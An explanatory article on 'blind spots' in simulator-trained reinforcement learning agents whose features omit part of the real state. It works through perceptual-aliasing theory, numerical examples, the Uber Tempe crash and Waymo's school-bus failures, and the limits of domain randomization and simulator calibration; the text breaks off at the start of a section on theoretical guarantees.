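# Blind spots in simulator-trained agents whose state representation is incomplete

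## What a simulator-trained agent sees, and what counts as a blind spot

Engineers often train robots and driving systems in a simulator before deploying them, because practice there costs less and crashes hurt nobody. But every simulator leaves things out, so an agent (any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) can finish training without information that matters in the real world. Two situations that call for different actions then look the same to it. It acts the same way in both and repeatedly gets one of them wrong. Researchers call such a situation, as the agent perceives it, a blind spot.

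*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018), a paper from MIT and Microsoft Research, gives the usual example. An imagined simulator teaches a car to drive, turn and stop appropriately but contains no emergency vehicles. The car does well in the simulator. When an ambulance approaches on a real road, the car should pull over and stop, but it confidently keeps driving because it cannot detect that its representation of the road is incomplete. The longer journal version, *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), adds that the car represents an ambulance and a big white car identically. More hours in the same simulator would not help, because an agent that cannot tell two situations apart cannot learn to act differently in them.

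### States, actions and values

The car in the example uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with numerical feedback. At each step the world is in some state, meaning everything that affects what happens next, such as positions, speeds and lanes. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that is high for good outcomes and low or negative for bad ones. If the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the world got there, the process is a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

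The agent wants more than the next reward. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, give the standard objective, the return, which adds up future rewards and counts later ones for less:

return at time t = r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

The action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a), is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. In every state, an optimal policy picks the action with the highest Q-value. Q-learning, a common training method, estimates these values and updates the estimates after each step. The difference between the Q-values of the best action and the action taken measures how serious a mistake is.

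All of this assumes that the agent observes the full state. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, the world still has a true state, but the agent receives only an observation, which may omit part of that state.

### Two worlds and the map between them

Ramakrishnan and colleagues model the simulator as a Markov decision process and the real world as a partially observable one. The agent's features define the simulator's states and are enough for acting well in it. Training produces the simulator policy, π, which gives an action for every description the agent can form. Real states contain more information than these features capture. A fixed map, O, turns each real state into an observation written in the agent's features, and many real states can produce the same observation. The map is deterministic, so blind spots do not come from sensor noise. The available actions are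 the same in both worlds, but real rewards and dynamics depend on the full state, including whatever O drops.

One of their test games, a variant of Catcher, makes the map easy to see. A paddle at the bottom of the screen moves left, moves right or stays put to catch falling fruit. The agent's description has three numbers: the paddle's horizontal position, the fruit's horizontal position and the fruit's height. In the simulator all fruit is good. In the version that stands in for the real world, some of the fruit on the right half of the screen is bad, and being directly under a bad one costs 100 points. A real state therefore has a fourth entry, the type of fruit, and O erases it. Good and bad fruit at the same spot give the same three numbers, and the policy steers the paddle towards both. (The paper writes the agent's set of states as a subset of the real set. Taken literally that does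 not fit, since a three-number description is not one of the four-number states. It is the list of features that shrinks.)

This merging of different states has an older name, perceptual aliasing. Whitehead and Ballard studied it in a block-stacking program whose sensors registered only the couple of objects it was attending to, so two different arrangements of blocks could produce the same 20-bit input. They showed its effect in a smaller problem with eight states in a row and a reward of 5,000 at the far end, where the correct move was always a step to the right. They made the third and sixth states indistinguishable. The estimated value of the merged state settles between the true values of the two, which makes it look too attractive from the fourth state, and the agent there learns to step back instead of forward. Even an agent that starts with the optimal policy drifts away from it.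 *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, a later paper, reserves the term for lookalike situations that need different responses. Its example is a robot that can only see forward and must decide whether to back up, when the right choice depends on whether a battery charger is behind it.

In this older work, aliasing is present during training and impairs learning. A simulator-trained agent encounters it only after training. No states are merged inside the simulator, so training can go smoothly and produce a policy that is optimal by every measure the simulator offers. These errors are hard to anticipate in large part because the training data contain no trace of them.

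### The definition

Aliasing does harm only when the policy's action is wrong for one of the states behind the observation, and somebody has to judge what counts as wrong. If the car is already parked at the kerb, for example, it doesn't matter whether the white vehicle going past is an ambulance.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues give that job to an oracle, a person or a better-informed system that sees the real state. The oracle need not be human. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can sense three-dimensional shape but not colour, while a camera is the other way round, so an agent with one sensor could learn from a system that has the other. Formally the oracle consists of two things: an optimal policy for the real world, which it follows when it demonstrates the task, and an acceptable function A(s, a), which returns 0 if action a is acceptable in real state s and 1 if it is not.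 An observation o is then a blind spot, written B(o) = 1, under this condition:

B(o) = 1 if there is a real state s such that O(s) = o and A(s, π(o)) = 1.

An observation o is a blind spot if the agent's learned action is unacceptable in at least one real state that looks like o to the agent. The formula printed in the 2018 and 2020 papers omits the condition O(s) = o, but the sentence after it includes it. The condition is necessary because without it, o would count as a blind spot if π(o) were a mistake in even one state, including states that don't look like o.

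An observation is a blind spot if the agent's action is bad in even one of the states that produce it, however rare that state is. The ambulance makes "big white car ahead" a blind spot even if the car meets a thousand harmless white cars first. Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a blind-spot model, which consists of a classifier that estimates the probability that B(o) = 1 and a threshold for acting on the estimate. The estimate can be close to 1 even when the agent's action is fine almost every time, so it is not the chance that the next action will go wrong.

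The set of blind spots also depends on how strict the oracle is. In their experiments, Ramakrishnan and colleagues derive the acceptable function from Q-values. They train a second agent on the full real-world state, compute the gap between the best action's value and each other action's value in every state, sort all the gaps, and choose a cutoff for what counts as acceptable. A strict oracle accepts only the optimal action. The lenient oracle has its cutoff at the 95th percentile of gaps in Catcher and at the 70th in their other game, a variant of Flappy Bird. A more lenient oracle yields fewer blind spots for the same agent and world, so a count of blind spots means little without the cutoff.

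### Missing features, ignored features and other causes of error

The car can fail to recognize an ambulance either because it cannot sense the distinguishing features or because it has learned to ignore them. MIT CSAIL's popular account, *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, describes a car that lacks the sensors to distinguish an ambulance from a large white car. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) gives a different cause for the same failure. Its car perceives many features and learns in training which of them to disregard. Since no ambulance ever appeared in the simulator, the features that would reveal one never affected the best action, and the policy gives them no weight. The car avoids other cars and is careful around trucks, but it does not treat an ambulance as a special kind of vehicle. In the paper's version of Catcher,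 all fruit in the simulator has the same size, so the agent likewise learns to ignore size, and large blue fruit later becomes its blind spot.

The policy gives the same action in both cases, but they differ in what can still be recovered. An ignored feature remains in the sensor data, where a second model can pick it up by checking what human drivers respond to. Retraining the policy on real experience could use it too, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues prefer to hand control to a human at such moments, partly because learning a correct policy can take far more data than learning where the old one fails. A missing feature leaves only indirect evidence. For example, ambulances tend to be large, and the car can measure size. In their 2018 paper, they assume that blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe. If this substantial assumption fails, a blind-spot model has nothing to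 learn from.

The 2019 paper also shifts the definition. A blind spot there is a region of *real states* in which the following holds, with Q computed for the optimal real-world policy:

Q(s, best action) − Q(s, agent's action) > ε.

The two versions are roughly consistent, since an observation is a blind spot if at least one of the real states that map to it lies in such a region. But an agent with a missing feature cannot tell which real state it is in, so while acting it can use only the version defined on observations.

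An agent can also make mistakes that don't come from a missing feature. The simulator's dynamics may be wrong, so that simulated brakes grip better than real ones on a wet road. Its reward may put too much weight on speed, or the engineers may have stopped training too early. Unlimited practice in the real world, with real rewards and the same sensors, would correct all three problems, but the agent would still not know which white vehicle is the ambulance. *A Characterization of Prediction Errors* (2016) makes a similar distinction for ordinary classifiers, using the term "feature blindness" for deficient features and separating it from errors due to insufficient data.

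People make both sorts of error, and Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, set up a mock kitchen to produce them. Participants had two minutes to study a menu of three dishes and then prepared 25 dishes from memory, with a short refresher after every five. The recipes called for salt and sugar, and the researchers had deliberately left the two indistinguishable. Across 2,420 recorded actions the error rate was about 24 percent. Salt and sugar mix-ups accounted for roughly 7 points of that, and other mistakes, such as forgotten ingredients, for roughly 17. A label on the jar would fix the mix-ups. Practice or reminders would help with the rest, and neither remedy does much for the other problem. (The 2021 paper uses "blind spot" for the hidden feature itself, here the location of the salt or the sugar, and codes its acceptable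 function the other way round, with 1 for acceptable.)

The formal definition does not separate errors caused by an incomplete representation from errors caused by poor training. B(o) = 1 wherever the policy takes an unacceptable action, whatever the reason. The early papers rule out other causes by assumption. The 2018 paper assumes that the policy is optimal in the simulator, and the 2019 paper assumes that the agent's real-world errors come solely from the features it left out. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues dropped the assumption of optimality in 2020, the agent marked more of its observations as blind spots and became more cautious. Most agents are imperfectly trained, so for them the label covers more than failures of representation.

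### Why a blind spot is not an outlier

Outlier and novelty detectors, which flag inputs far from the training data, cannot find blind spots caused by a missing feature. The car's observation of the ambulance is identical to its observation of a white car, so the distance between them is zero. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that outlier detection needs the features that distinguish the unusual case, which the agent lacks. They add that blind spots are systematic regions of the agent's representation, not rare instances. "Big white car ahead" may be one of the car's most common observations. In this respect a blind spot resembles what researchers on classifiers call an unknown unknown, an input on which a model is wrong and highly confident.

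Ignored features give a detector more information. One that reads all the sensors might notice that something about the ambulance is new, but it would also notice everything else that is new. If the simulated trees are green and the real ones are red, for example, the difference is large and appears everywhere, but it has no bearing on how to drive. Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that outlier detection would therefore have low precision, meaning that most of its alarms would be false. They did not run an outlier detector to test this, but one of their experiments comes close. They built a version of their system that kept every feature, instead of only those that helped to explain what the human drivers did, and tried it in a driving game with this difference in tree color. It handed control to the human in every state, because every state had red trees in it.

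## How states that look alike to the agent lead to confident errors

In the ambulance example, suppose a large white vehicle approaches and the car can either keep driving or pull over. For illustration, suppose driving on earns a reward of 1 if the vehicle is a van and −100 if it is an ambulance, while pulling over earns 0 either way.

In the simulator every large white vehicle is a van. Driving on earns exactly 1 each time, so the estimated Q-value of driving on settles at 1, and the rewards behind the estimate do not vary at all. On a real road, some share p of these vehicles are ambulances, and the average reward changes:

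value of driving on = (1 − p)·1 + p·(−100) = 1 − 101p.

Driving on is therefore the better choice as long as p is below 1/101, or just under 1 percent.

| Share of ambulances | Always drive on | Always pull over | Tell them apart | Loss from not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (simulator) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.495 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| 1/101 | 0 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 2% | −1.02 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

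If 0.5 percent of large white vehicles are ambulances, a thousand of these vehicles include five ambulances. A car that always drives on gains 995 points from the vans and loses 500 on the ambulances. Its net score of 495 is higher than it would get by always pulling over, so driving on is the best single action even though it is wrong for every ambulance. At 2 percent, the best single action is to pull over for all thousand vehicles, even though 980 of them are vans.

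Training on real roads would let the car learn only which side of the break-even point it is on. The last column of the table shows how much more reward a driver who can recognize ambulances would get than the best single action provides. More training can't reduce that loss, because even perfectly accurate estimates would be averages over two situations that need different actions. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give this as a reason to learn where the policy fails instead of updating it, since any update changes the action for vans and ambulances together.

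A car that always pulls over may still have a blind spot, depending on how strict the oracle is. A strict oracle counts stopping for a van as an error, so "large white vehicle" is a blind spot whichever action the car takes. A more lenient oracle might tolerate mistakes with a 1-point penalty but not those with a 100-point penalty. The cautious car then has no blind spot here, but it stops far too often.

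### Policies that see only the current observation

The simulator policy is memoryless, meaning that its action depends only on the current observation. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) found no upper limit on how much such a policy can lose when states look alike, even if only two do.

Their proof uses a problem with two states, two actions and a single observation. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. The action that gives R in one state gives −R in the other. An agent that can see the state earns R at every step, for a return of R/(1 − γ).

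A memoryless agent that always takes the same action can earn R once at best. That action moves it to the state where the same action is wrong, and it stays there, paying R at every step:

R − γR − γ²R − … = R − γR/(1 − γ).

With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the informed agent's return is 10 and the memoryless agent's is −8. The gap is proportional to R, so it can be arbitrarily large. Singh and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning may perform much worse when even a little of the state is hidden.

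Tossing a coin at each step does better than any fixed choice here. The expected reward is then 0 at every step, so the return is 0 instead of −8, though this is still far below the informed agent's 10. (Randomizing beats the fixed choice in this problem whenever γ is above one half.)

Choosing at random would not help the car deal with the ambulance, however. If it drives on with probability q, its average reward is q(1 − 101p), which always lies between the rewards for always driving on and never driving on. Randomizing helps in the two-state problem because a wrong action leaves the agent in a state where repeating it is wrong again, and varying its actions gets it out. The car's mistake with one vehicle has no effect on what the next vehicle is, and randomizing does not help it tell the vehicles apart.

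The 1994 paper also derives what Q-learning converges to in such problems if the agent explores with a fixed policy that tries every action. The Q-value of an observation becomes an average over the states that produce it, weighted by how often the agent is in each one. For a single decision with no later consequences, this is the calculation in the table, and a Q-learner on a road with 0.5 percent ambulances would arrive at 0.495. Because of the weights, the learned values depend on how the agent behaved during training. When the agent sees the full state, the final values don't depend on how it explores, as long as it keeps trying everything.

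Incomplete state information also makes it less clear which policy is best. With full information, some policy is best from every state. Singh and colleagues construct a four-state problem in which making one action more likely raises the value of one observation and lowers the value of another. No memoryless policy is best for both, so choosing a policy requires deciding how much each observation matters.

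These are worst cases. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, memoryless policies perform fairly well in many partially observable tasks, although finding the best one is NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently for large problems. The harm depends on how much the right actions differ between the lookalike states and how serious a mistake would be. With an emergency vehicle, the right actions differ greatly and a mistake is serious.

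### When remembering the past helps

An agent that remembers its last action can solve the two-state problem almost completely by alternating between the two actions. At worst, the first action is wrong and earns −R, and every later one is right. With the same numbers as before, the worst-case return is −1 + 9 = 8. Remembering the last action is enough because the agent's actions move it between the hidden states in a predictable way.

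The car's actions don't affect whether the white vehicle is a van or an ambulance, so a record of those actions doesn't help the car tell which it is. Memory can help only if earlier observations contain evidence of the hidden feature. For example, the car might have seen cars further back move aside for the white vehicle, or seen it cross a junction on a red light.

Even a weak clue can change the best action. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the vehicle is an ambulance, given a clue, are the original odds multiplied by how many times more often the clue occurs with ambulances than with vans. If 0.5 percent of the vehicles are ambulances, the original odds are 1 to 199. Pulling over becomes the best choice when the odds reach 1 to 100. A clue twice as common with ambulances is therefore just enough to make the car pull over, though it would then stop for about a hundred vans for every ambulance.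 A clue a thousand times as common with ambulances would raise the odds to about 5 to 1. If the clue is equally common with both, the odds stay at 1 to 199, however long the car's memory.

Some learning methods fail to use available information that would distinguish states that look alike. In another example from Singh and colleagues, two different observations both lead to the same third observation. After the first, a reward of 2 reliably follows one step later, and after the second it does not. An agent that remembered the earlier observation would know whether to expect the reward. But a method that updates each value using only the next reward and the value of the next observation gives the first two observations the same value, because the next step looks identical.

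Singh and colleagues object that methods for inferring the hidden state from past observations usually rest on strong assumptions, such as a known number of states, and can need a lot of data. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, call these methods "notoriously expensive".

A simulator-trained agent must also learn what a trace of something hidden means. If no ambulance ever appears in training, cars moving aside have no connection with any reward, so training doesn't teach even a network with memory to keep track of them. Similarly, policies can learn to infer hidden parameters from history only if the simulator varies those parameters.

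### Why uncertainty estimates can miss the problem

One safeguard is to have the agent estimate its own uncertainty and act cautiously when the estimate is high. A common method trains an ensemble of models, each on a different random sample of the data, and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Another, dropout, runs a single neural network several times with different random parts switched off and compares the predictions. Ramakrishnan and colleagues mention a robot that uses such estimates to move slowly where uncertainty is high and speed up where it is low.

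Disagreement among the models in an ensemble indicates how firmly the data determine a prediction. In the simulator, every model learns from many cases in which the car meets a large white vehicle, drives on and receives a reward of 1. Every random sample of those cases shows the same outcome, so every model predicts 1. When a real ambulance approaches, the models receive the same observation as in training and agree again. A robot that speeds up when it is confident would therefore speed up as the ambulance approaches.

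Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that uncertainty estimates are misleading when the agent's representation is too limited, and that the agent makes the resulting mistakes with high confidence. They argue this from the structure of the problem but did not test it, since their baselines were different ways of combining an oracle's labels, not uncertainty estimators. The argument is still hard to dispute when a feature is missing, because no calculation can give different outputs for a van and an ambulance if the agent receives identical inputs for both.

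Real driving data would help only if the agent used them differently. Suppose that each model in an ensemble learns from 20,000 large white vehicles, 0.5 percent of them ambulances. The models' estimates of the average reward would all be close to 0.495 and would typically differ by about 0.05. With more data they would agree even more closely. The danger appears in the spread of individual rewards, which are nearly always 1 and occasionally −100, with a standard deviation of about 7. A model that predicts the full distribution of rewards, not only the average, could learn to flag this observation as risky, but it would need data that include ambulances, and the simulator provides none.

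An ensemble has a better chance of exposing the error when the feature is among the network's inputs but is ignored. Suppose the network has an input for flashing lights, but the lights never came on in training. The connections from that input may still have their random starting values, which differ between models, so the models may disagree once the lights flash. They may just as easily disagree about an irrelevant change, such as a new kind of tree. If training has pushed those connections to zero in every model, all the models will ignore the lights, and the lights will cause no disagreement.

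### Two games with a hidden feature

Ramakrishnan and colleagues built this mechanism into their two test games, each of which has a training version and a changed, "real-world" version.

In Catcher, each fruit starts at a random horizontal position and falls straight down at a constant speed. The agent observes the state vector [x_p, x_f, y_f], which gives the paddle's horizontal position and the fruit's horizontal and vertical positions. In the simulator, its reward at each step is W − |x_p − x_f|, where W is the width of the screen, so the reward is highest when the paddle is directly under the fruit.

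In the changed game, each fruit on the right half is bad with a fixed probability. A bad fruit reverses the reward to |x_p − x_f|, so the agent earns more the further the paddle is from the fruit. The agent also receives the 100-point penalty if the paddle is exactly underneath.

Suppose the screen is 10 units wide and nine out of ten fruits on the right are good. Directly under a fruit, the paddle earns 10 if the fruit is good and −100 if it is bad, an average of −1. One unit to the side, it earns 9 or 1, an average of 8.2. An agent that retrained in the changed game without seeing the type of fruit would therefore do well to hover just beside each one. This is a sensible compromise, though not the best position for either type. Memory would not help the agent do better, because good and bad fruit fall in the same way. Only the reward reveals the type, and the policy does not take rewards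 as input.

The second game is a version of Flappy Bird, in which a bird must fly through the gap between an upper and a lower pipe. The agent observes [y_t, y_b, y_a, v_a, Δx], which gives the heights of the top pipe, bottom pipe and bird, the bird's velocity, and its horizontal distance from the pipes. It can move up or do nothing, in which case gravity pulls it down. It earns 10 for getting past a pipe, loses 10 for crashing, and earns 0.1 whenever it flies above a certain height. The simulator has both high and low pipes, and the agent learns to fly high and swoop down when it needs to.

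In the changed version, the pipes are made of steel or copper, and the agent cannot observe which. Copper pipes close to the ground can cause heavy wind, so the bird should approach them low. At copper pipes, the reward is 0.1 for flying low and −100 for flying high. Steel pipes keep the old rules. Two pipes can therefore give the agent the same five numbers but require opposite approaches. Based on these height rewards alone, flying high is no longer worthwhile once about one pipe in a thousand is copper. The simulator policy on its own scored about −319 in the changed game, compared with about 13 for an agent that asked the oracle at every step.

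In both games, the agent can observe a clue to the danger. Bad fruit falls only on the right, and wind is dangerous only at pipes near the ground. The games therefore satisfy the researchers' assumption that blind spots correlate with observable features. If bad fruit could fall anywhere, a fruit's position would no longer help separate safe observations from dangerous ones. Because the researchers added the hidden feature to each game themselves, the games show how the failure works but not how often it happens outside a game.

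### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

Accident investigations provide some evidence from real roads, although the cars involved were not developed only in simulation. Uber, for example, tested its cars on public streets, and its engineers regularly reviewed the recorded video as part of development.

On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of these test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), that reconstructs how the software classified her in the seconds before the crash.

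Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", its category for unknown objects, and then as a vehicle again. It switched between the two several times before briefly classifying her as a bicycle, then as "other", and then as a bicycle again.

These changes mattered because the software predicted an object's movement from its typical goal, such as following a lane, and its tracking history, the record of where it had been. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier history. It also gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. After such a change, the software made the same prediction for a woman walking steadily across the road as for an object standing still.

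At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software still treated the pedestrian as a stationary object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it placed her fully in the car's path, too late to steer around her. It then waited one second before braking, because Uber had programmed in that delay out of worry about false alarms. The car was traveling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

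The NTSB's account shows that the system lost a distinction, but for a different reason than in the ambulance example. The information was in the sensor data and even in the system's memory, but a design rule discarded it. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed. The error was also not a confident one, since the classification changed repeatedly over several seconds, which another part of the system could in principle have treated as a warning.

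A second gap is more like the simulator's missing ambulances. Fortune (2019) quoted the NTSB as saying that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The accident report specifies that the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, though it could predict from their speed that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Uber claimed to the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

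The NTSB judged that the probable cause was the human operator, who was looking at her phone and failed to watch the road and the system, rather than either of these gaps. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency also faulted Uber for inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, and found that the company had not properly managed the dangers of a system with known limitations.

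### Waymo's robotaxis and school buses

When a school bus in Texas stops with its red lights flashing, other drivers have to stop and stay stopped. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into driverless Waymo cars that failed to do so. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) cites a media report of a car that failed to stop and remain stopped for a bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's system had over 100 million miles of real driving experience by then, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

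Waymo's explanation for this failure, given when it recalled the software in December 2025, differs from the ambulance problem, although in both cases a detail of an otherwise ordinary large vehicle changes the right action. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus, then moved off before it had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo had designed the cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, a car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the path.

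If this account is right, the car had detected the bus and was yielding to it, but the software then prioritized the wrong rule. The observation still meets the formal definition of a blind spot because the action was unacceptable, even though no feature was missing. The account comes from the manufacturer, which could examine its own logs but also had an interest in naming a cause it had already fixed. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by November 17, 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behavior and no collisions.

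Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after the update. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, put the total at about two dozen by January, using figures from the Austin school district. They also report that Waymo met the district in December to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". This is at most a hint that the cars had trouble recognizing some of the lights, because a company would collect the same data to rule that out.

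The NTSB's preliminary account of one of the later incidents, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus on January 12, 2026. The car then sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

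The software identified the distinction that mattered and sent a query about it, so it did not make a confident error. The person acting as the oracle gave the wrong answer. The software may have been poor at reading the lights, since otherwise it would have had little need to send the query, but the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

NHTSA also began a review of Waymo's recall on November 9, 2026, covering 2,895 cars, because most of the school bus violations had happened after the company said the fix was complete (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and look for the causes of the later violations. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Possible causes of the later violations include the cars' failure to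 tell different situations apart and wrong answers from remote assistants.

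## Why varying or calibrating the simulator does not restore a missing feature

No simulator matches the real world exactly, so engineers try to compensate for the difference. Domain randomization trains an agent across many versions of the simulator, in the hope that it will also cope with the real world. System identification tunes the simulator until it reproduces measurements from the real machine. Both methods have a good record. In their review *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) credit domain randomization with contributing to some of the field's most impressive results, including four-legged walking and champion-level drone racing.

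Ramakrishnan and colleagues object that varying or calibrating the simulator assumes the agent's representation is good enough to act on. They concede that an expert who knew what was missing could add it, but say a gap often remains even after extensive engineering.

### How the two methods work

To use domain randomization, a designer lists the simulator parameters that might differ from reality and gives each one a range. At the start of each practice run, or episode, the program draws a value for every parameter, and the agent practises in the resulting world. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return across all these worlds:

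π_DR = the policy π that maximizes the average of V(π, M) over randomly drawn simulators M,

where V(π, M) is the expected return of policy π in simulator M.

In *RMA*, for example, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot with friction coefficients from 0.05 to 4.5, payloads of up to 6 kilograms, and motors at 90 to 110 percent of their normal strength. Designers can also randomize appearance. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) covered simulated objects with random, unrealistic textures. They reasoned that with enough variety in training, the real world might look like "just another variation". The network they trained could locate real objects to within 1.5 centimeters.

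System identification starts with data from the real machine. Engineers record a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions), replay the same actions in the simulator, and search for the parameter values θ that bring the simulated states closest to the recorded ones:

θ_fit = the values θ that minimize the average of ‖s_sim(t; θ) − s_real(t)‖² over all time steps t.

They then retrain the policy in the fitted simulator. Many projects do both, fitting the simulator first and then randomizing around the fit.

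### The real world has to be in the family

Both methods are limited to simulators that the designer's parameters can describe. Randomization aims for parameter ranges wide enough to include the real system, according to *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026). Fitting requires a parameter setting that at least approximately reproduces the real system. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) explicitly assumes that the fitted parameters capture the main discrepancy between simulation and reality.

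In their review, Aljalbout and colleagues give a six-step recipe for moving a policy from simulation to reality. The first step is to design a simulation that represents all the relevant variables, so a missing feature is a failure at that step. Testing in the real world, the fifth step, may expose the omission, but the sixth step only adjusts the simulator's parameters and retrains the policy. They also credit domain randomization with reducing every kind of reality gap, which is plausible only if the first step succeeded.

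A simulator can include a parameter but give it the wrong range. In an experiment in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026), the simulator drew a mass between 0.5 and 1.5 when the true value was 2, so the agent never trained with the right mass. Widening the range fixes this, and some methods do so automatically as the policy improves, but widening can't add a parameter that the simulator lacks.

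### Factors that never vary, or vary unseen

If the designer of the driving simulator randomizes the weather, the road surface, and the size, color and speed of other vehicles, the car may practise in a million different worlds that contain no ambulances. It will probably drive better in rain, but "large white vehicle" will remain a blind spot.

Randomization can even teach an agent to ignore a feature. Random textures carry no information about where an object is, so training favors a network that disregards texture, as Tobin and colleagues intended. But if a designer makes the lights on simulated vehicles flash at random, without changing what the car should do, the car learns to ignore flashing lights. Varying the size of the fruit in Catcher while all of it stays good would likewise teach the agent to ignore size.

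Randomization is a good remedy when the agent can sense the feature and somebody has thought of it. For example, the designer can add ambulances with flashing lights to the simulator and reward the car for pulling over. Because the car can already sense the lights, retraining can teach it to respond to them.

Adding ambulances to the simulator helps much less when the car lacks the feature that distinguishes them from vans, because it must still learn one action for both. The action it learns depends on how often the designer makes ambulances appear. With the rewards from the earlier example, the car learns to pull over for every van if half of the simulated white vehicles are ambulances. If only 0.5 percent are, it learns to drive on, as it did without them.

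Overly cautious policies are well known in robotics. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) write in *ASAP*, a paper on humanoid robots, that randomization can make policies too conservative for agile movement. Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in a policy trained to be robust to hidden differences in load and friction. Too much caution may be the better mistake around ambulances, but the car still can't tell when caution is needed.

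### A friction value that no floor has

Fitting the simulator to real data can only change the values of the parameters it already has. The data reflect the missing factor, so its effect ends up in those values.

Suppose a warehouse robot moving at a speed v of 2 meters per second brakes as hard as the floor allows. It slows at a rate of μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.8 meters per second squared, and stops after a distance of v²/(2μg). Dry floor has a μ of 0.8 and wet floor a μ of 0.2. The simulator has a single friction parameter, and neither it nor the robot represents wetness.

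Engineers record 100 stops, 90 on dry floor and 10 on wet, and choose the μ that minimizes the squared error in the rate of slowing. The best fit is the average:

μ_fit = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

| Floor | Friction coefficient | Stopping distance from 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 0.26 m |
| Wet | 0.2 | 1.02 m |
| Fitted simulator | 0.74 | 0.28 m |

The fitted simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.74, which matches no floor in the warehouse. In that simulator, a policy that starts braking 0.4 meters from a shelf stops with room to spare, and it also works on dry floor. On wet floor, the robot loses only a fifth of its speed and hits the shelf at about 1.6 meters per second. More data of the same kind won't help. Recording 10,000 stops instead of 100 reduces the standard error of the friction estimate from 0.018 to 0.0018, but the estimate is still about 0.74.

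The engineers could instead treat the leftover error as noise and randomize friction around the fitted value. The error has a standard deviation of 0.18, so the wet floor lies three standard deviations below the average. If they draw friction from a normal distribution with this spread, about one simulated stop in 740 happens on a floor at least as slippery as the wet one, compared with one in ten in the warehouse. If the simulator redraws the noise at every time step, good and bad grip largely cancel out within a stop, and long slides almost never occur.

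An engineer who plotted the individual errors would notice a problem, because 90 stops would be slightly quicker than predicted and 10 would be far slower. Engineers can therefore use calibration data to find a missing factor that affects motion, if the recordings include it and they examine more than the average error. But discovering that there are two kinds of floor doesn't enable the robot to detect which kind it is on.

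With more parameters, the problem can be harder to see. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a robot arm pushing a block across a table, where extra resistance could come from a heavier block, more friction or both. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) reports a case in which the misfit left no sign. The observed pendulum gradually lost its swing, while the simulated one swung forever. The fitting method used a summary of the data in which this loss looked mainly like a smaller swing, so the observations resembled those from an undamped pendulum with a lower amplitude. The paper's method is meant to correct for faulty simulators, but the summary gave it no evidence of the fault. The paper proposes adding information, such as recordings for which the true parameters are known.

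### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out conditions under which randomization is certain to do well. They consider a set of M simulators with the same states and actions but different dynamics. One of them, M*, is identical to the real world, though the agent doesn't know which one it is. They measure how much a policy loses compared with the best policy for the real world:

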